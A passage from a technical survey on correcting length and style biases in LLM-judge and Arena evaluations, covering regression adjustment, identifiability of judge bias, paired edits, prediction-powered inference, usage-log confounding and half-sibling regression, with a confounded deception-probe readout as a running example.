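The first term is the difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The function tanh is almost linear for small differences and levels off for large ones, because a very long answer gains little from extra length. The third term allows for the difficulty γₓ of each instruction x, which may affect the two models differently.

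Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, using all models together, and then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

In an invented example that leaves out the instruction term, θₘ − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the log-odds are 0.36, which is a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, which is a 40% chance. The corrected number is still a proper win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

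In causal inference, this kind of estimate is called a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of one variable on another while a third is held at a chosen value. Here it is the effect of replacing the baseline with the evaluated model if their answers had equal length. This interpretation requires that nothing outside the regression influences both an answer's length and the verdict. The instruction term partly addresses this, since some tasks are harder and also call for longer answers. It doesn't account for quality differences among a model's answers that correlate with length, so κ can still bias the result. The estimate also requires some extrapolation. One version of GPT-4 wrote answers averaging 1,140 in length against the baseline's 2,049, so the regression had to predict verdicts at a length the model rarely reached. The adjustment raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and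 moved it up 20 places.

The main evidence for the correction is a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation (Spearman) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is plausible but not certain, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07. The Arena's ranking isn't ground truth for quality, because its voters may also prefer longer answers and it didn't correct for style at the time. The higher correlation suggests that the correction removed length preferences that GPT-4 had and the voters didn't share, but it can't show whether the correction removed the right amount to measure quality.

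The correction also made it harder to gain points just by asking a model for longer answers. The baseline model's win rate, which had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, now stayed between 41.9% and 51.6%. The effect was much smaller for some other models, such as Claude 2.1, whose range narrowed only from 15.2 to 12.1 percentage points. Some of the remaining difference may be real, because a model told to be as concise as possible could leave out useful content.

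Dubois and colleagues attacked the length correction by deliberately entangling length with quality. They took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The short answers were now the bad ones, so the regression attributed their poor quality to their length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. Length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. In the linear model, this attack corresponds to making κ very large.

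Their remedy is a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term accounts for poor performance first. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, more than three times the uncorrected figure. A simpler correction, which averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones, did far worse. The attack raised the corrected score by 40.8 points, probably because the few intact answers made up most of one group and so counted for half of the score.

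### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site had collected over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strengths from paired comparisons, to these votes. Each model has a strength θ, and the log-odds that model A beats model B are θ_A − θ_B, so a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time.

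Fitting this model is a logistic regression with one row per vote. The row contains 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the outcome is whether the left model won. That makes it easy to add other features. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) added four, so that the log-odds became

θ_A − θ_B + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + φ₃z₃ + φ₄z₄

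The features z₁ to z₄ compare the two answers' lengths in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in markdown, a notation that chat interfaces display as formatting. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, and Li and colleagues then normalised this ratio. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The strengths θ are the style-controlled scores.

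Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, which means that an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win 56% of the time against an equally strong opponent. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When Li and colleagues left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists are longer on average, so the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. This is the same problem as a slope of β + ρ, but here the omitted variable is length instead of the target.

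The version of this analysis in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) (LMSYS is the research group that started the Arena) lists how the ranks changed. These are some of the overall ranks, several of which are ties:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
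| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After regression adjustment, Grok-2 mini fell from a tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18th place. Claude 3 Opus rose six places overall and seven on a subset of hard prompts, from 14th to 7th. Markdown affected Opus's rank more than length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficients and how unusual its style is, so a model that uses little formatting can gain a lot even if the formatting coefficients are small.

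It's unclear whether the new ranks are more accurate. The regression includes every model's strength, so differences in average style between good and bad models don't distort the style coefficients. But it assumes that a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones. LMSYS acknowledges this weakness and gives the example of a chain-of-thought explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression would count part of that benefit as style, and models that explain their reasoning would lose credit for it. Randomised trials, which LMSYS hoped to run, could settle the question by changing length independently of quality.

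In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues at the Arena (2025) later added the number of emoji and the sentiment of the answer to the list of features. Arena gives a similar warning about this analysis, since answers with a positive tone may also be better.

The site still controls for style, and Arena's *FAQ* describes the ranking as a Bradley–Terry model with additional features for style. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that in August 2025 the leaderboard for search-based answers went back to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The entry implies, but doesn't state, that style control was the default for other text rankings. A style coefficient from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

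In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases. It had started turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles partway through the conversation, with two randomly chosen models. In the resulting votes, users favored the model on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings.

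The left-hand bias is close to an ideal case for regression. If the site assigns the two sides at random, side is unrelated to answer quality, so the coefficient estimates only the bias. The company feature is less clear-cut because a model may be better at continuing a conversation in the style of its own family, in which case some of its advantage reflects quality.

### Is style a confound at all?

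All of these corrections assume that style should be removed. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. If the leaderboard is meant to show which answers people like, clear formatting is part of what it measures, and the uncorrected ranking is the right one. If it is meant to show which model gives more correct and useful information, a preference for formatting is a confounder, except where formatting makes the information easier to use.

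The case for correction is stronger when an LLM judge stands in for human readers. A preference the judge shares with readers may be legitimate, but one that only the judge has is a bias. *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study of five judges mentioned earlier, compared the judges' preferences with people's. It had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content in markdown and in plain prose for 50 questions, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. Because the content within each pair is the same, the results don't depend on whether better answers usually have more formatting. People then chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs.

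| | Net preference for markdown, 50 pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Human annotators | not measured | 57% | 43% |

The net preference is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, while the human annotators were close to indifferent.

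The human figure comes from only two people, one of whom was the study's author. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as by chance, and the 95% confidence interval for their preference runs from roughly 44% to 70%. Llama's 73% is barely above this range, but the judges could declare a tie, while the annotators always chose. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown in 22 of 23 pairs and GPT-4o in 16 of 28, or 57%, the same as the human rate. So the gap is large for four judges even with the uncertainty about human preferences, and there is no sign of one for GPT-4o. All five judges are models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

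The results also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred markdown in every mathematics pair, but in creative writing their net preferences were only +0.25 and zero, respectively, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Each of these figures rests on 10 questions. *Judging the Judges* suggests that headers and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would make part of the preference legitimate for those topics. A single markdown coefficient would then remove too much from some answers and too little from others.

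An adjustment meant to predict human preferences should replace the judge's style coefficient with the human one, rather than set the style term to zero as length-controlled AlpacaEval does for length. With identical content, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 90% preference for markdown corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, and the human annotators' 57% to 0.28. The correction should therefore subtract 1.92 rather than the full 2.20. The difference is small here because the annotators had little preference, but it could be large for length if people value more detailed answers.

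A coefficient also applies only to the judge and prompt used to estimate it. When *Judging the Judges* asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, Claude's net preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49, while GPT-4o's preference for padded answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A more elaborate procedure, which used a scoring rubric and presented the answers in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Anyone who changes the judge's prompt therefore has to estimate the coefficients again.

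Even after an LLM judge's verdict is corrected for style, it may not measure substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Removing the effect of style would fix this only if style were the main reason for the mismatch.

*Judging the Judges* recommends putting all answers into the same format before the judge sees them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Using a common format avoids the need to estimate a coefficient, but it would also remove whatever formatting contributes to a reader's understanding. Length has no equally simple fix, since shortening an answer usually means deciding what to leave out.

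## Why scores alone cannot separate quality from bias, and what trusted labels add

Arena's regression can estimate the effect of length because it assigns each model a single strength, and each model writes many answers of different lengths. This does not work for ranking individual answers, such as when choosing the best five of thirty candidate responses. Each answer has only one length, so the data cannot show how the judge would have rated it at another. A regression can still produce a corrected ranking, but the size of the correction comes from an assumption the researcher made beforehand.

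### What comparisons leave open

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined the correction that most people would try first. It gives each item i its own quality θᵢ and a fixed feature xᵢ, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The log-odds that the judge prefers item a, shown first, to item b are

θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + ω

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a style term. The coefficient c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers, and ω is its preference for whichever answer comes first. In the linear model, θ corresponds to the target, x to the confound and c to β.

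Now choose any number δ, add δxᵢ to the quality of every item, and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) + ω

The new qualities add δ(xₐ − x_b) and the new coefficient subtracts the same amount, so the probability of every verdict is unchanged. Because both values of c predict the same verdicts, we can't use the verdicts to choose between them.

Suppose that answer A is elaborate and answer B is terse. After many comparisons in both orders, we know that the judge's log-odds for A are 1, which is a 73% chance of preferring it. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

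| Explanation | θ of A | θ of B | c | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better and the judge is unbiased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B is better and the judge is strongly biased | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Adding more items doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown quality. With 30 items there are 32 unknowns, and the comparisons determine only 30 combinations of them. They determine each item's apparent quality, θᵢ + cxᵢ, up to a constant shared by all items, and they determine ω if the judge sees pairs in both orders. The shared constant doesn't affect the ranking. But the comparisons can't determine how much of an item's apparent quality is real quality and how much is bias.

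Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts from four open models. They fixed c at a series of values, found the best-fitting qualities for each, and measured the fit in nats. A difference of 1 nat means that one value of c makes the verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as another does. Across 48 pools of items, moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the fit by 0.0000 nats. The result was the same in the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

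These zeros are a check of the algebra and the software. Any set of verdicts, including random ones, would produce them, so they provide no evidence about how biased the four judges are. Xu and colleagues also say the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician. They object to people reporting debiased scores as if the data had determined the bias.

### How the prior fills the gap

Software still returns a single value of c because the model includes a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any data. Here the priors are that the qualities and the bias are all probably near zero. Among the explanations that fit equally well, the software picks the one with the smallest values, since large qualities are less plausible under these priors than a large bias.

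In the two-item example, the study's settings give c = 0.83 and a quality difference of 0.17, so the answers look almost equally good. If we keep the same verdicts but make the prior on c fifty times as strict, c falls to 0.09 and the quality difference rises to 0.91.

The software attributes even more to bias when there are more items, because one coefficient can account for a pattern that would otherwise require changes to many quality estimates. With 30 items, half of them elaborate, Xu and colleagues' formula for the chosen c gives 99% of the slope from regressing apparent quality on x. This is almost exactly residualization, so it also removes real quality if elaborate answers are better. In their experiments, plain residualization did as well as the full Bayesian model; both averaged 0.85 on the measure described below.

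Some versions of the method learn the width of the prior from the data, but this only selects among priors, and each prior is a different assumption about how quality and elaboration are related.

### Where the assumption helps and where it hurts

The correction should work well when quality and the confound are unrelated, and Xu and colleagues built a benchmark where that is true. Each pool had 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Every answer combined six true or false statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In half of the answers, each statement also came with an authoritative-sounding but empty clause. Five answers in each pool had no false statements, and the benchmark measured recall, the share of these five that appeared in the judge's top five.

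Of the 15 judges, five were reasonably competent but clearly biased towards elaboration:

| Judge | Pools | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The gains of 0.20 to 0.32 are large, but only those for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant on their own. The study's exact test can't give a p-value below 0.06 with five pools, or below 0.25 with three. Across the five judges, the average gain of 0.24 is significant.

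Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five answers without help, so the correction had nothing to improve, though two of the seven had only one pool each. A perfect score doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. DeepSeek-V4-flash had an estimated c of 0.63 and still scored 1.00, presumably because it detected the false statements easily. The same preference could affect its score when the answers are closer in quality.

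Correcting a judge that has little or no bias can make it perform worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, fell from 0.93 to 0.87 after correction, and a simulated judge with no bias fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to score higher. Correcting for length reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, which has seven ranked answers per prompt, the correction reduced recall of the top two from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 produced the rankings. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a correction that removed a real bias would look harmful. SummEval has less of this problem, although human raters can also favour length.

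The study shows the correction working on outside data with LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with human labels. Some subsets were designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive. On the Neighbor subset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while human labelers preferred it in 13%. Correcting for length and format raised agreement with the labels from 0.58 to 0.86 on Neighbor and from 0.63 to 0.80 on another adversarial subset. On ordinary pairs, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93.

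Xu and colleagues make clear that this correction learned its coefficients from the human labels, so the result doesn't show that the method works without labels. If the longer answer is right in only 13% of the Neighbor pairs, always choosing the shorter one would also score about 0.87 without a judge. The gain may therefore come as much from how the subset was built as from better use of the judge's verdicts.

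In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and it turned into harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60. This crossing point rose with stronger bias, as in the linear model, from 0.22 at c = 0.5 to 0.60 at c = 3. It also rose with pool size, from 0.22 with 15 items to 0.52 with 60. Researchers can't use these values as thresholds in practice, because computing the correlation requires already knowing the quality of the items.

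### Rendering the same content twice

One remedy is to compare two versions of the same answer, a terse one and an elaborate one. This is a paired edit, and the two versions share a single θ. When the judge compares them, quality cancels and only the biases remain:

- with the elaborate version first, the log-odds that it wins are c + ω
- with the elaborate version second, they are c − ω

If the elaborate version wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, the log-odds are 2 and 0, so c = 1 and ω = 1. With c = 1, elaboration accounts for all of the judge's 73% preference for answer A, so A and B are equally good.

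Xu and colleagues tested this by analysing the same verdicts in two ways. One analysis gave every version its own quality, and the other gave both versions of an answer the same quality. This is how much the fit changed as c moved by up to 1 from its estimate:

| Answers, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate qualities | 0.0000 nats | 0.0000 nats | 0.0000 nats | 0.0000 nats |
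| Shared qualities | 10.8 nats | 30.8 nats | 75.3 nats | 172.7 nats |

With shared qualities, more data does help, though the prior still pulls c towards zero. With 40 answers and a weak prior on quality, the estimate was within 0.09 of the value from the data alone, on average. At the prior strength the study used elsewhere, the difference was 0.30, which isn't negligible for a coefficient often between 1 and 2. This is ordinary shrinkage, which a researcher can reduce by weakening the prior or adding comparisons.

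In principle, one answer in two versions is enough to identify c, but a precise estimate takes many such pairs. A researcher could therefore rewrite a sample of the items and apply the estimated coefficient to the rest. This assumes that the judge's bias is the same for all items and that natural differences in elaboration affect its scores the same way the edits do.

The method also assumes that the rewriting leaves quality unchanged. This is a much safer assumption than the prior's, because a person can check it by reading the two versions. It holds almost by definition when the added clauses have no content, but it is doubtful when the rewriting adds an explanation that helps the reader. In that case, c would include a real improvement in quality.

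### Using trusted labels as a gate

When rewriting isn't possible, a small number of trusted labels can show whether a correction is doing more good than harm. Xu and colleagues propose a gate that works as follows:

1. Choose K pairs of items and obtain a trusted verdict on each, from people or from a much stronger judge.
2. Rank all the items with and without the correction.
3. Count how often each ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts.
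4. Use the correction only if its ranking agrees at least as often as the uncorrected one.

The test of the gate covered 60 pools, with the trusted pairs drawn 100 times in each, giving 6,000 decisions for every value of K. The serious error is to turn the correction on when the feature is a legitimate sign of quality. This happened twice with 5 labels and never with 10 or more. However, repeated draws from one pool aren't independent, so the result for 10 or more labels should be counted as zero errors in 60 pools, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6.0% of pools (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

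The gate is so cautious that it misses many useful corrections. Where the correction would have helped, the gate applied it in 22% of cases with 5 labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, the gate's average recall was 0.76, compared with about 0.61 for no correction and 0.85 for always correcting. The 22% and 59% rates are surprisingly low for the rule in step 4. With 5 labels the two rankings should often tie, and the rule applies the correction when they do, so the experiment may have required a clear improvement before applying it.

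Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. If the same decision applies to 100 similar pools, the labels add only about 10% to the total cost. For a single pool, gated evaluation with the cheap judge costs about $0.15, while a frontier judge costs $0.28 and reaches higher recall without correction. The savings depend on reusing the decision, which stops being valid if length starts to track quality in later pools.

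A strong judge model is also a risky source of labels, because it may have the same bias. A gate that used GPT-4's verdicts on Nectar would keep the length correction off whether or not length indicates quality there. Human labels are safer if the labelers don't have the bias too.

### Correcting an average with a small labelled sample

The gate uses its labels for a yes-or-no decision about one suspected confound. If the goal is an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, the same labels can correct the number directly. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set it out for any cheap prediction of an expensive measurement. The estimate is

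(mean score of the unlabelled items) + (mean of label − score over the labelled items)

The first part is precise but biased. The second part estimates the bias from items that have both a score and ground truth for the target. If the labelled items are a random sample from the same population, the second part cancels the first part's bias on average, however bad the scores are. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator".

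Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 70% of them. The judge and people both grade another 200, chosen at random. The judge passes 142 of these (71%) and the people pass 120 (60%). The judge alone passes 26 answers, and the people alone pass 4. The mean difference between the people's grades and the judge's is therefore (4 − 26)/200, or −11 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 59%.

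The 95% confidence intervals show what each source of information contributes:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 59% | ±5.2 points |
| The same, with λ = 0.73 | 59% | ±4.9 points |

The judge's interval is very narrow but probably doesn't contain the true rate. The corrected interval is as narrow as the one you would get from about 340 human labels without a judge.

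The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies every score by a number λ before applying the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, setting it to 1 gives the original method, and the best value depends on how closely the scores and labels agree. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the scores are biased. A good choice of λ ensures that the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone, which the original method doesn't guarantee.

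The better a judge predicts the labels, the fewer labels are needed. As a rule of thumb for averages, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) puts the fraction of labels saved at about R², the share of the variation in the labels that the scores explain. R² is 0.48 in the example, so the judge saves about half of the labels. In six scientific applications, including galaxy classification and protein analysis, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 15 to 60% fewer labels to detect an effect.

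LLM judges can do much worse than this. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They hid 90% of the votes and estimated Claude's win rate from the remaining votes and the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, a 90% interval based on the judge alone never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. Intervals from the tuned method contained it about 90% of the time in all six.

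This is good evidence that the correction removes the bias, but the corrected intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, which is very imprecise for a win rate near 0.5. A plain average of the 41 to 49 visible votes would have had an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added almost nothing. This fits the rule of thumb, since the error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply an R² of only about 0.02 for the worst combinations and 0.22 for the best. Without tuning, the intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, clearly wider than those from the votes alone.

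### What the labels must satisfy

Prediction-powered inference corrects a mean readout without the researcher having to know what confounds it. Take the deception probe with readout T + 0.8C, and a model whose responses have an average T of 0.2 and an average length C of 0.5. The mean readout is 0.6. On a random labelled sample, label minus readout averages −0.4, and adding this to the mean readout gives the correct mean, 0.2. The same method would have removed an effect of sarcasm or formatting.

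But the labels have to come from the same population as the scores. If the researcher labels responses of average length (C = 0) from another source, the mean error is zero and the estimate stays at 0.6. Labelling only the responses that the probe flagged is no better, because it selects for errors in one direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some differences between the two populations. Chen and colleagues leave the problem open for LLM judges and give changes in response style as an example.

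This correction is easiest to get wrong when comparing models. If a team labels a mixed sample of answers from two models and subtracts the average error from both models' scores, the difference between the scores doesn't change. Each model needs its own labelled sample, which becomes expensive for a leaderboard with many entries.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can sometimes reuse labels from one model to correct another model's scores. It estimates how often the judge passes good and bad answers, then calculates the true pass rate that would produce the judge's overall pass rate. In the earlier example, the judge passed 96.7% of good answers and 32.5% of bad ones. Suppose a second model's true pass rate is 30% and the judge makes errors at the same rates, so it passes 51.8% of that model's answers. Subtracting the first model's 11-point correction gives 41%, while Rogan–Gladen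 gives the correct 30%. However, the error rates will differ if the second model has a more appealing style, which is the usual worry. The estimator also becomes very noisy when the judge is weak, with intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide in Chen and colleagues' Arena test.

The labels must also be ground truth for the target. If the annotators prefer long answers, the corrected average will include that preference. There have to be enough labels, too. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas became unreliable with fewer than 20 labelled items.

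Finally, the method corrects average scores but not individual scores. It shifts every score by the same amount, so a long honest response that scored as more deceptive than a short deceptive one still does, and the probe's AUROC stays the same.

To correct single readings, a researcher has to model how the error varies, and the labelled sample can help with this too. In the running example, the error S − T is 0.8C, so regressing it on length gives a slope of 0.8, whatever the correlation between length and deception. Regressing the readout itself on length gave 1.4 when that correlation was 0.6. If the noise had the same variance as the target, the slope estimated from 100 labels would have a standard error of about 0.1. However, this regression again needs a list of suspected confounds, because it only removes errors that its features can predict.

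### Usage logs and a small experiment

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) apply this idea to usage logs, where people choose a model and then rate its output. The log is large, but the characteristics that lead someone to choose a model can also affect the rating.

For example, suppose half of all users like brevity and would rate a terse model 0.8 on average and a detailed model 0.6. The other half like detail and would rate them 0.4 and 0.8. The detailed model is better across all users, at 0.7 against 0.6. Now suppose 45% of the users who like brevity choose the terse model, but only 5% of those who like detail do, and everyone else chooses the detailed model. In the log, the terse model's average rating is 0.76 and the detailed model's is 0.73, so the ranking is reversed. Labelling a random sample of the log wouldn't help, since the ratings are genuine and the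 bias comes from which users chose each model.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to determine how well each model would do if everyone used it. The experiment shows how users rate a given output on average, and the simulator shows which outputs each model would produce. Averaging the ratings over those outputs gives the model's value. The log isn't needed for this, but it can make the estimates more precise.

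The proof needs several assumptions besides randomisation. The experiment must cover the kinds of outputs that the simulator produces, and its prompts must represent the population of interest. Users must rate a given output the same way in all settings, and their hidden preferences must affect the output only through the recorded prompt. This last assumption fails in multi-turn conversations, where users steer the model, so the result covers only single responses.

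The method they call grounded correction uses the log as follows:

1. Train a model on the log to predict the rating of any output.
2. Apply it to the outputs in the experiment and subtract the actual ratings to get its errors.
3. Fit a simple regression that predicts these errors from a few features of the prompt and output.
4. Subtract the predicted error, or some fraction of it, from each prediction.

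Cross-validation on the experimental data chooses the fraction used in the last step. This method can change how individual predictions rank, unlike prediction-powered inference, which subtracts one average error.

On one benchmark, with 48 news articles, 20 summarisation systems and 48 combinations of settings, grounded correction ranked fourth of six methods on average, behind the uncorrected log model. The ranking was by regret, which is how much worse the recommended summary was than the best available one. The best method, CVCI, fits one model to both the log and the experimental data, and uses the experiment to decide how much weight to give the log.

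With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental ratings, grounded correction had a regret of 0.020, compared with 0.013 for the log alone and 0.017 for the experiment alone. With 200 ratings, all three had regrets between 0.012 and 0.014. On a second benchmark, which tested coding, other methods that used the log beat grounded correction throughout.

These results show that a correction fitted to 20 ratings can add more error than it removes. It doesn't follow that confounding in logs is usually harmless. Jin and Syrgkanis created the logs and experiments artificially from stored outputs, and the uncorrected log model might do much worse on real logs with stronger self-selection.

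The same happened with averages. Jin and Syrgkanis tested a doubly robust estimator, which adds the average error from the experiment to the average prediction, much as prediction-powered inference does. For the model trained on the log, the estimator reduced the typical error in a system's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.046 with 100 experimental ratings and to 0.031 with 800. For a model trained only on the experiment, it raised the error from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 ratings, which is only about five for each of the 20 systems.

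In the pass-rate example, 200 labels were clearly enough to make the correction worthwhile. The judge was wrong by about 11 points, and the estimate of this bias had a standard error of 2.6 points. With ten labels, the standard error would have been about 12 points, about as large as the bias.

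## Co-located proxies: when they remove the confound and when they remove the signal

A co-located proxy is a second number taken from the same source as the readout. Researchers can residualize the readout on it without trusted labels, which are expensive, or paired edits, which only work for confounds that someone knows how to edit. Astronomers have found planets this way, using proxies that contain almost none of the signal they want to measure. Proxies taken from inside a language model often contain more of that signal.

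### Half-sibling regression

NASA's Kepler telescope observed about 150,000 stars over four years to detect the dimming caused by a planet passing in front of its star. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that this dimming was often orders of magnitude smaller than the effect of telescope errors. But those errors affect many stars at once, while a planet dims only the star it orbits.

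In *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (2015), Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues predicted each star's measured brightness from the measured brightness of many other stars and subtracted the prediction. They named the method half-sibling regression because two stars' measurements share one parent, the telescope, but each also has its own parent, the star. The same seven authors published a journal version, *Modeling Confounding by Half-Sibling Regression*, in 2016.

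Their model is

Y = Q + f(N)

where Y is the measured brightness, Q is the star's own contribution, N is the state of the telescope and f(N) is its effect on the measurement. Y corresponds to the readout, Q to the signal and f(N) to the confound's contribution. The other stars' measurements, X, are the proxy. The estimate of Q is Y − E[Y | X], where E[Y | X] is the average Y for a given X.

The method needs X to be independent of Q. In that case X can't predict anything about Q, so E[Y | X] is the constant E[Q] plus the predictable part of the telescope's effect. Subtracting it leaves Q intact apart from its average. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the result is

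E[Var(f(N) | X)]

which is the variation in the telescope's effect that X can't predict. If X determines f(N) completely, the error is zero. The telescope's effect may be nonlinear, but it has to add to the signal. The error shrinks if the proxies become less noisy, or if the researcher uses more of them and their noise is independent.

Independence is easy to defend for a telescope. *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) points out that instrument noise can hardly be related to whether a pixel contains a planet. Astronomers can also choose proxies that are physically separate from the target. *The unpopular Package* (2021), which describes software for the TESS telescope, explains that the target and proxy pixels must be more than a few blur widths apart, so that no star illuminates both. Independence can still fail. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that if the target star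 and the other stars vary with the same strong rhythm, a simple regression removes some of that rhythm from the target.

The method did well in practice. Kepler's errors grew after a technical failure in 2013, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* reports that the method was the first to detect the planet candidate EPIC 201912552 in data collected after the failure.

Language models have no equivalent of the distance between two pixels, because any component of an activation vector may carry information about the target. The closest substitute is probably the order of the text. Most language models process text from left to right, so activations on the prompt can't depend on what the response contains. But they can depend on an instruction to lie, in which case a proxy taken from them would still carry information about deception.

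### Noise and leakage

To see what happens when the proxy is imperfect, take the deception probe S = T + βC, without noise, and let length be unrelated to deception. The proxy is

P = C + λT + u

Here λ is the leakage, meaning how strongly the proxy responds to the target relative to the confound. The term u is noise unrelated to either, and σ² now stands for its variance. Regressing S on P gives the slope

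b = (β + λ) / (1 + λ² + σ²)

and the residual

S − bP = (1 − λb)T + (β − b)C − bu

The first coefficient shows how much signal remains and the second how much of the confound. The last term is noise that the correction has added. With β = 0.8, four proxies give these results:

| Proxy | Slope b | Residual | Correlation with T | Variance of S absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | T + 0.8C | 0.78 | – |
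| Exact (λ = 0, σ² = 0) | 0.80 | T | 1.00 | 39% |
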